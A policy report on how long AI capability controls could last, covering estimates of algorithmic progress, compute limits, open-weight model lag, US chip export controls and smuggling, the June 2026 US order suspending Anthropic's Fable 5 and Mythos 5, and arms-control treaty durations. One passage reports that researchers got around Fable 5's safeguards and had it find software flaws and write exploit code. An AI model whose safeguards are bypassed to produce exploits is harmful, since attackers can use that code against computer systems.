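Here q is the quality of a model's methods and data, and s is how much additional compute raises capability. To estimate s, the team compared models within three families of Meta's LLaMA, since models in the same family share their methods and data but differ in compute. The average estimate was 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year, or exp(0.297/0.168).

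The result depends heavily on s, which comes from only 12 models. The fall is fourfold using LLaMA 2 alone and twentyfold using LLaMA 3.1 alone. Across all three families, the factor ranges from 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, so their figure isn't meant to include what followers gain by copying.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of a series of capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold fall each year, while a weighted average gives about 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

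The higher figure of 60 depends heavily on one capability level, where the compute needed appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, and with the other weights unchanged, the average drops to about 25. The author doesn't fully trust the 60 and estimates the overall rate at about 20, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 200.

In the comments, a critic argued that the estimate started from unusually wasteful models, such as xAI's Grok 3. The author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The average fell to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim that those models drove the result. Other objections still stand. Developers may train newer models to do well on the tests, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more for each answer. Even so, the two made similar forecasts for the following year.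 The author predicted a twentyfold fall and the critic about thirteenfold.

Epoch AI's article reviews most of this evidence and calls it "pretty shoddy". Its author's best guess, which covers all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

The rate to plan a control around depends on whether existing models already have the ability in question. If they do, a terrorist group that wants the ability can use those models for help, so the catch-up rates of 16-fold or more are the better guide. The lower rates fit better for abilities no model has yet, because there is no system to copy.

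### How long a chip limit could last

A simple formula turns these rates into years. Suppose a capability takes C0 FLOP to train today, somebody outside the controls has C1 FLOP available, and the requirement falls k-fold each year. After t years the requirement is C0/k^t. It reaches C1 when

t = ln(C0/C1) / ln(k)

The largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored has 16 H100s. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in a common number format. If training uses 40% of this capacity, the cluster can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, which is 1/2,500 of the compute for a model that needed 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

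| Yearly fall in compute needed (k) | Basis | Years until 16 H100s can train the model in a year | Years until one chip can do what 16 can do today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Low end of the updated 2024 interval | 19 | 6.8 |
| 3 | Central estimate from 2024 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.9 | 0.7 |

The years in the table are illustrative calculations and don't come from any of the studies. They assume that k stays constant, which is a strong assumption over 19 years. The group would also need data and skilled engineers, which could make the wait longer. More efficient low-precision arithmetic could give the group about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, shortening the times in the third column by about 12%.

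The last column shows the problem for inspectors. Scher and colleagues point out that if training requirements fall threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors must find shrinks at the same rate. An agency that began by looking for clusters of 16 chips would have to look for single chips after two and a half years. If requirements fell 60-fold a year, that would happen after about eight months. In its draft, MIRI expects the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take about two years, so at the faster rates the limit could be out of date before the search was over.

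Cheaper hardware matters most when algorithmic progress is slow. The draft limits computing power, so a group that obeys it gains nothing by buying newer chips, but a group that hides its chips is limited by its budget and can buy more computing power as prices fall. If operations per dollar keep doubling every two years, the cost of training the model falls faster than the compute it needs, and the 19 years become about 10. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, cheaper hardware saves only a couple of months.

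Misjudging how much compute the dangerous capability initially needs changes how long the control lasts by less than one might expect. If the capability needs ten times more compute than assumed, the control lasts 2.1 years longer at k = 3 and about seven months longer at k = 60. By comparison, raising k from 3 to 6 shortens the control by 2.8 years.

### When people can download the model instead

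Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, measured on a combined index of AI tests. It had earlier estimated the gap at three months.

Open models lag somewhat further behind closed ones in hacking ability. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

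These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests suggest. If so, the four-month gap on Epoch's index could be nearly eight months.

Eight months is still shorter than any time in the table's third column. The companies that publish weights are large developers that can use thousands of chips to catch up, while the table describes a group with only 16. If a chip limit doesn't also cover publishing weights, it may delay a small group from training a model by years but still let the group download an equivalent one within months.

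The group still has to run the models it downloads, and the largest open models need expensive servers. Toner estimates that it takes a couple of years before an ability can run on a gaming chip. One comparison in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the wait could be shorter. Qwen3-30B, an open model small enough to run in compressed form on a high-end home computer, did better than a Qwen model more than twice its size released seven and a half months earlier, and took about a tenth of the compute to train. Adding those months to the four-month lag between closed and open models gives roughly a year. But this is only one pair of models, and the smaller one produced much longer answers and cost more to run.

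### Whether restrictions would slow the decline

The 19-year case requires k to fall to 1.5, half the lowest central estimate. Governments might try to lower k by limiting compute, restricting research, or both.

A cap on compute would remove the gains from larger training runs. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the capability of the best models has been rising by 0.55 a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that with training compute held fixed, algorithmic progress alone would add about 0.3 a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3 a year, an improvement that now takes one year would take almost two.

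That estimate assumes that researchers would keep finding better methods at the same rate, but they might not if finding them takes large amounts of compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, published by Epoch AI, describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances and some small tests. The team found that the biggest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 has also said that many ideas look good in small experiments and then fail in large ones.

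Some methods also help more as training runs get bigger. An experiment described in Epoch AI's article compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP and including later improvements gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of it came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

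If that is right, much of what looks like steady invention came from using a few ideas in ever larger training runs, and a compute cap would stop those gains. The underlying rate of progress at 10^23 FLOP, close to what the 16-chip group could manage, would be about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would take nearly ten years before the group could train the model in the example. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this estimate extends the trend by five orders of magnitude.

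The evidence on the other side is mostly about data. Epoch AI's article attributes much of the recent gains to better data, including text written by other models. It notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress depends mainly on larger runs. Researchers might be able to keep improving data under a compute cap. The author thinks AI systems doing the research could also work around a compute shortage, though probably not easily.

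A cap on individual training runs also leaves room for many experiments. A company with 100,000 H100s, running its chips at 40% of capacity, could do more than 1,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year. To slow the search for better methods, governments would have to limit the total compute used for experiments or control what researchers try. MIRI's draft does the latter by allowing only approved methods in medium-sized runs.

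Nobody has tested how much a ban on AI research would slow progress. Company secrecy offers a weak comparison. OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy didn't stop followers from catching up. The catch-up rates for 2023 to 2025 are higher than the older estimates, although the estimates were made too differently for a strict comparison. Pilz and colleagues say that new methods now spread through leaks, staff who change jobs, and researchers who have the same idea independently. A legal ban would go further than secrecy because it would also apply to the people making independent discoveries.

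A single breakthrough could undermine even a successful ban. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 when it was introduced. At k = 3, that equals about 1.8 years of ordinary progress. At k = 1.5, it equals almost five years, so such a discovery would cut the 19 years to about 14, perhaps with little warning. Scher and colleagues also worry about entirely different approaches to AI that need far less compute.

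Progress will probably slow somewhat if governments restrict both compute and research. It could plausibly fall to 2-fold a year, which would give a little over 11 years in the example. The evidence doesn't justify relying on a rate of 1.5-fold a year for two decades.

### Why controls on the frontier wear out more slowly

With a control that always applies to the most advanced systems, such as Amodei's waiting period, regulators don't have to track each ability as it becomes cheap to reproduce. Better methods help the leaders as well as everyone else, and the leaders also buy more chips. According to Pilz and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. A group limited to 16 chips would find last year's abilities easier to reproduce while falling further behind the newest models. Regulators could therefore keep watching a few companies.

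The leaders' advantage shrinks if they reach a performance ceiling or stop increasing their spending. It also shrinks if the best model's weights leak, because whoever obtains them has a frontier model without having trained one.

During a halt, the leaders in AI stop advancing, so others can catch up. The forbidden capability also stays the same, while the compute needed to reach it falls every year that research continues. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research are meant to slow that fall.

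But unlike controls on existing abilities, a halt prevents anyone from stealing the forbidden system's weights, publishing them or training a cheaper model on its answers, as long as nobody has built the system. Only algorithmic progress, cheaper hardware and extra compute at the time of use would then weaken the halt, so it should last longer than the catch-up rates suggest. It would last longer still if the forbidden system needs far more compute than today's models, though nobody knows how much it would need.

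## What long-running controls cost and how well they have worked on AI

A control can stop being worthwhile while it still works. Its drawbacks include expenses in a government's budget, such as inspectors' salaries, but many go unrecorded, such as medicines that arrive later and research that scientists decide not to try.

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of the halt they propose. It would give up useful AI abilities and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections might leak secrets. The halt would also create some ways for authoritarian rule to arise, though they think the present race is riskier in that respect.

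Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, shares several of these worries in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI development a good deal, and he wants governments to develop the ability to slow or stop it in case they need to. His doubts are mostly about how restraint would work in practice.

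### Four kinds of cost

Administration and inspection are the easiest costs to measure. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, has a budget of $235 million for 2026 and has asked for $450 million for 2027, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). Only part of this pays for controlling AI. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee notes that the bureau processed over 45,000 licence applications in 2024, and most of its work has nothing to do with AI chips. But the budget also excludes what companies spend checking their customers.

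An international halt would need inspectors with continuous access to data centres in many countries. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that members would also have to pay to monitor countries outside the agreement. This would cost each member most in the early years, when there would be many outsiders to monitor and few members to share the work. The cost to each member might then fall as more countries joined, and rise again once inspectors had to look for smaller clusters.

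The benefits people forgo are probably worth much more than the inspectors' budget, but nobody has a reliable figure. Suppose, for illustration, that each year's new AI models would add 1% to a country's annual output. A pause would then cost the country 1% of a year's output in the first year, 2% in the second, when it is missing two years of improvements, and 3% in the third. In total, a three-year pause would cost 6% of a year's output and a ten-year pause 55%, because the total rises roughly with the square of the pause's length.

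The example leaves out any disaster that the pause prevents and any new uses people find for existing models. It also leaves out a cost that Carlsmith mentions. Safe superintelligence might help protect civilisation from other dangers, so delaying it could make people less safe in some ways.

AI researchers would be the first to lose privacy and research freedom. MIRI's draft would bar citizens of member states from helping with banned research anywhere in the world, and they could face arrest even if they moved to a country outside the agreement. Auditors would work inside selected organisations. Governments would discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states. To soften the impact, the MIRI team proposes paying former AI developers to move into safer research, which would also make them more expensive for a hostile state to hire.

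Ordinary users can also lose privacy. With its Fable 5 model, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this harms its relations with customers.

Legislators sometimes narrow such restrictions before they take effect, but they have no chance to narrow a control adopted in secret or by emergency order. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight Institute essay, describe a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

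Carlsmith worries most about the concentration of power. An agreement that only stops progress, which he calls "red-lighting", needs fairly simple institutions. But a long halt also has to allow safety research and eventually approve new models ("green-lighting"). He thinks an international body would struggle to evaluate those models unless its members shared algorithms and other secrets, which could push development towards a single centralised project. The functions needed to end a halt safely would therefore also give the most power to whoever runs it.

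He also worries that if governments carry out restraint badly, democracies might give up ground to authoritarian states, or the public might turn against AI safety without AI having become any safer. Progress that accumulated during the pause might also reach a society that had not adapted to it.

### From a data centre to a home computer

Inspectors intrude on more people as the thing they are looking for gets smaller.

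| What inspectors look for | Whom they have to watch | How they can do it |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre with thousands of chips | Chip makers, data centre operators and their largest customers | Sales records, electricity use, inspectors on site |
| A rack with about 16 chips | Universities, start-ups, resellers and small hosting companies | Compulsory reporting, whistleblowers, police work, inspections at short notice |
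| A single machine | Anyone who owns a powerful computer | Purchase records, monitoring software, tracking of downloads, searches of homes |

The easier ways of detecting AI chips, such as monitoring electricity use, stop working when there are few chips to find. An H200, one of Nvidia's AI chips, draws up to 700 watts. A data centre with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts before cooling, so the local power company has to know about it. A rack of 16 needs about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. To find clusters that small, inspectors depend much more on people reporting themselves or one another. MIRI's draft provides for inspections within 24 hours when there is a credible concern, and offers whistleblowers protection and asylum.

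Remote detection sometimes still works at this scale. Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 restricted Nvidia chips inside the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava found them because Nvidia's monitoring software was accessible from outside the network. It could not tell where the chips physically were, and anyone trying to hide them could have blocked outside access to the software.

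An inspector can learn very little from looking at the hardware of a single machine. The same graphics chip can run a game or an AI model, and some people have already converted gaming chips for AI work. To find out which it is running, the authorities would have to search the machine or monitor it with software that the owner can't remove. They would have to do this to a great many people who had done nothing wrong. MIRI's team rejects this step, but at the mid-range rates in the previous section, one chip could do the work of 16 within one to two and a half years.

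Scher and colleagues hope for tamper-resistant chip features, which could reduce the intrusion. These features would help most with new chips in data centres and least with old chips already in people's homes.

### Four years of chip export controls

The longest-running control on AI is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced on 7 October 2022. It has no end date, so it gives some evidence of how an indefinite control on AI changes over time. Its purpose is to hold back China's military and preserve the American lead, not to keep AI away from terrorists.

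The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had to keep rewriting its chip export rules. The original version relied partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia designed models for China that stayed within the limits. A year later, BIS revised the test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS now looked at performance density, roughly how much processing a chip does for its size. BIS also extended licence requirements to 43 countries because chips were reaching China through third countries.

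In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened controls on chipmaking machines and added more than 140 names to the Entity List, its export blacklist, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. The following month, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a worldwide licensing system for chips and a control on the weights of advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce this rule.

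The rules have since moved in both directions. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that covered affiliates of blacklisted companies. In January 2026 it loosened the controls on chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out. Until then, officials had presumed that they would refuse a licence to sell an H200 to China. Now they would consider each application, provided that:

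- sales to China of a given chip stayed below half of its sales in the United States
- American customers did not have to wait longer as a result
- an independent American laboratory tested the chips before export
- the buyer screened anyone who would use them remotely

The United States also takes 25% of the revenue from these sales. Legis1 reports that the first official confirmation of H200 shipments to China came at a congressional hearing in July. The conditions on these sales concern American supplies and checks on the buyer. They don't test whether the danger that justified the original control has passed, so they are not relaxation conditions in the sense relevant to this debate.

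Renting chips abroad remained a large gap in the controls. An investor quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) said the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". A customer in Shenzhen could legally log in to a data centre full of Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

BIS moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That amount equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them for such a customer.

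Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre won't share information about its customers, the government will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report regularly.

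In four years, officials have gone from checking the chip to checking its destination, then its user, and then the user's parent company. Kapoor and Narayanan predict this escalation, although so far it has affected companies and not private individuals. But the November rule removed the control on closed model weights by formally withdrawing the 2025 framework, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

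### How many chips get through

Estimates of smuggling vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The Center for a New American Security estimated that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled in 2024, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports a later estimate, by Isabel Juniewicz for Epoch AI, that smuggled computing power had reached the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

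The research firm SemiAnalysis believes more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. That would be between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, depending on the type, according to *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* in Tom's Hardware.

Investigators can document much less. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that studies trade records, traced 50 suspicious shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. In a single case, prosecutors allege that smugglers diverted at least $510 million of servers to China within a few weeks in 2025 and showed inspectors replicas in their place.

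How much smuggling matters depends on how much computing power China has altogether. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two independent estimates, one based on supply and the other on what Chinese models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is within a factor of ten. If the figure is right, Juniewicz's central estimate would be about a quarter of the total, with an interval of 10% to 57%. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the share is about a third, and possibly more than half.

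Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says that the diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent. But Nvidia has a commercial interest in keeping the rules light, and court cases include only the smuggling that was caught. Even if the figure is correct, it could still represent many chips. Nvidia says tens of millions of its chips are in service in approved countries, and half a percent of 20 million is 100,000, enough for a very large training run.

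The enforcement unit that has to catch the smugglers is small. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as Under Secretary of Commerce, told Congress in July 2026 that the unit was "spread too thin" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He asked to increase its budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669, with 65 enforcement officials abroad instead of 25. He also said the unit should be orders of magnitude larger. By comparison, one intermediary in the case with the replicas bought about $2.5 billion of servers.

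BIS made more than 1,400 checks on buyers in 60 countries in the 2024 fiscal year, although it had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025. Kessler pointed to a rise in penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but the three settlements he described involved chipmaking equipment, design software, and electronics and software for cars, not AI chips.

Prosecutions for chip smuggling have increased. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Investigations can be slow, however. BIS opened one into the Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed the following month. A joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments in November 2026 announced no charges against the company.

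Controls depend on political priorities as well as staff. By July 2026, BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global (2026). An indefinite control can weaken in this way without anyone formally relaxing it.

### Whether the chip controls have worked

Supporters of the controls can point out that China still depends on American chips. Chinese developers still train their models on cutting-edge Nvidia hardware, according to an analyst quoted by AFP in The Korea Times. Training on Chinese chips can take more time and engineering, and of 22 notable models Chinese companies had developed by 2025, only two used Chinese chips, according to Expansión. Black-market prices for restricted hardware have doubled in recent months, which suggests that smugglers are not meeting demand.

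The controls might achieve more if the United States enforced them fully. Expansión quotes Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as estimating that, with no exports to China in 2026 and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China.

Critics reply that the controls have given China a reason to replace Nvidia. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued this when he lobbied for more sales. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and the Chinese government has reportedly been reluctant to buy Nvidia's H200 chips even though Washington now allows the sales. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek have also released models that compete with American ones.

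Neither critics nor supporters of the controls can show what China would have done without them. Its government wanted a domestic chip industry anyway, so critics can't attribute all of Huawei's progress to American policy. Supporters can't attribute the whole gap between American and Chinese models to the controls either, since American companies were ahead before 2022. The controls have also changed too often to isolate the effect of any one version.

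The evidence suggests that controls have delayed Chinese AI companies rather than stopped them. These companies have less computing power than they would like, but enough to build models some months behind the frontier. Even a much greater shortage would only delay them. If the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every six months, a developer with 1/31 of the leader's compute can match any given training run about two and a half years after the leader. Copying from the leader's models would shorten the delay.

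Whether a delay is enough depends on the purpose of the controls. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival benefits every year the rival is behind, and can decide annually whether that benefit justifies keeping the controls. Delay helps much less if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability from terrorists, because once a Chinese developer publishes a model that has it, anyone who can run the model has the ability despite the chip controls.

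The record is less informative about a jointly enforced halt, because China has been the target of the American controls and has strong reason to evade them. If China helped enforce a limit, smugglers would lose their largest market and inspectors could work inside the country. But the record does show how hard a regime would be to sustain if one major power stopped cooperating.

### The order of June 2026

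The United States briefly used its export laws on AI models themselves. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organisations, to help them defend computer systems. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either version without a licence.

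The order applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited a risk of military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia using the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

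The order in the letter was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allies lost some of their ability to defend against cyberattacks. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

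According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order because researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models, including some from competitors. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order withheld an ability that attackers could easily get elsewhere. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own risk evaluation, but the government did not publish the order or the evaluation alongside it.

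Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later he ended the requirement for both models, and most users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Eighteen days passed between the first letter and the last, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

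In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often, so programmers still face a small inconvenience from a control that has ended. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of attempts to bypass safeguards, and computing power for testing.

The legal basis was new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. BIS had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. One of the laws Lutnick relied on authorises "interim controls" on emerging technologies, but his letter set no end date or condition for lifting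 the order.

Officials could act so quickly partly because few people had to agree. Kessler said the letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licences. Members of Congress from both parties questioned how BIS was making policy. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to setting major policy through private letters to individual companies. CyberScoop quotes Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, warning of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

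The order completely stopped access to the models. Anthropic kept them on its own servers, so it could switch them off in an evening and restore them later, which would have been impossible with open weights. But the order delayed the spread of a capability by at most 18 days, and perhaps not at all if other models could do the same things.

Its effect on relations between companies and the government lasted longer. On the day Lutnick exempted Mythos 5's trusted users, another developer announced that it was giving its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The executive order Trump had signed on 2 June made such cooperation voluntary. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order.

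## What past arms control shows about duration

The American chip controls are only four years old, while some arms control agreements have lasted for decades. Governments have tried most of the possible ways to set the duration of such agreements.

| Agreement | In force | Term | Notice to leave | Verification | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | To the end of 1936, then open-ended | Two years | No inspections | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
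| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970– | 25 years, then unlimited | Three months | International inspections of members without nuclear weapons | Still in force; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Unlimited | Six months | Satellites and other remote means | The United States withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | 1975– | Unlimited | Three months | None | Still in force; the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
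| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | Unlimited | Six months | On-site inspections for 13 years | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of a breach |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 15 years, extendable by five at a time | Six months | On-site inspections, data exchanges | Expired |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Ten years, extendable by up to five | Three months | On-site inspections, data exchanges | Expired |
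| Iran nuclear deal | From 2016 | A separate term for each limit | No clause | International inspections | The United States left in 2018; UN sanctions returned in 2025 |

Except under the naval treaty and the Iran deal, a state that wanted to leave also had to declare that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

In a simple comparison, treaties with unlimited terms lasted longer than those with fixed terms. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years and the BWC has passed 50, while the naval treaty and the two START treaties lasted 13 to 15. But governments choose a treaty's term to suit its subject, so the unlimited terms may have little to do with why those treaties lasted longer.

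### Why states set end dates

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos uses a formal model to predict when states will set an end date for an agreement. In the model, they are more likely to set one when the future is uncertain and when they dislike risk, and less likely when renegotiating would be burdensome.

Suppose a treaty is worth 10 a year to each of two states. After five years, an unforeseen event makes the same terms worth 25 to one state and −5 to the other. Neither state knows in advance which it will be. The average is still 10, but under an unlimited treaty the loser will want to leave or cheat, and both states know this when they sign. With a five-year term, they can bargain again and divide the total of 20 more evenly. The end date is worth having unless renegotiating causes more trouble than it prevents.

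Koremenos's favourite case is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, in which exporting countries accepted quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They could agree because the quotas were temporary, and the quotas were changed in 1968, 1976 and 1983. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Koremenos notes that Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% over those two decades, yet the countries kept cooperating.

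She tested the theory on 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations Treaty Series. In 60% of them, the states were highly uncertain about how the agreement would turn out, and these agreements were more likely to have an end date. "(Re)discovering the continent", the opening chapter of her 2016 book, reports that more than 80% of the economic agreements had an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

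Koremenos also objects to researchers who count an expired agreement as a failed one. An agreement can end because it has achieved its purpose, just as treatment ends when a broken leg heals. She adds that an unlimited term can signal a weak commitment, because states will promise something forever if it hardly changes what they do. She thinks the coffee agreements demanded more of the United States than the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date.

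The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited warships only until the end of 1936, but its rules for submarines had no time limit. They required a submarine's crew to get a merchant ship's passengers and sailors to safety before sinking it. These rules placed no burden on navies in peacetime, and both Germany and the United States abandoned them during the Second World War.

### Agreements that reached an end date

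The closest precedent for a fixed-length pause is a pause in building battleships. In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit the total tonnage of their largest warships and, with a few exceptions, to start no new battleships for ten years. In 1930 they extended the pause to the end of 1936, which suggests states can renew a pause while they still want it.

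The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives two reasons why Japan accepted naval limits. Japanese moderates feared an arms race would strain the economy, and the head of the delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the limits would also shrink the American fleet. By 1934 a more militaristic government resented the smaller share that Japan had accepted.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan. Its limits would continue after 1936 unless one of the five powers gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in the last days of December 1934, almost the latest it could do so and still end the treaty in 1936. Time magazine reported that everyone had long expected it.

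So the other navies had two years to prepare. On 1 January 1937, the first day without the treaty, British shipyards laid down two new battleships. Later that year Japan began the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The designs and orders for these ships were ready before the limits ended, and critics of a fixed AI pause worry about the same kind of overhang.

The limits had also shifted the competition to cruisers. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies built more of them until the 1930 treaty restricted how many they could have.

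A fixed-term treaty can expire before its replacement takes effect, as START I did. The treaty, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1991, cut each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty*. It expired in December 2009. The two governments could have extended it but preferred to replace it, and the replacement did not take effect until February 2011, so for 14 months neither side had a right to inspect the other's missiles.

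The 14-month gap did little harm, since both sides expected a new treaty and neither could have built a much larger arsenal in that time. A gap that long in an AI agreement might not be as harmless, because it is about twice the American lead over China in AI.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Both had made the required cuts by February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The treaty allowed an extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired.

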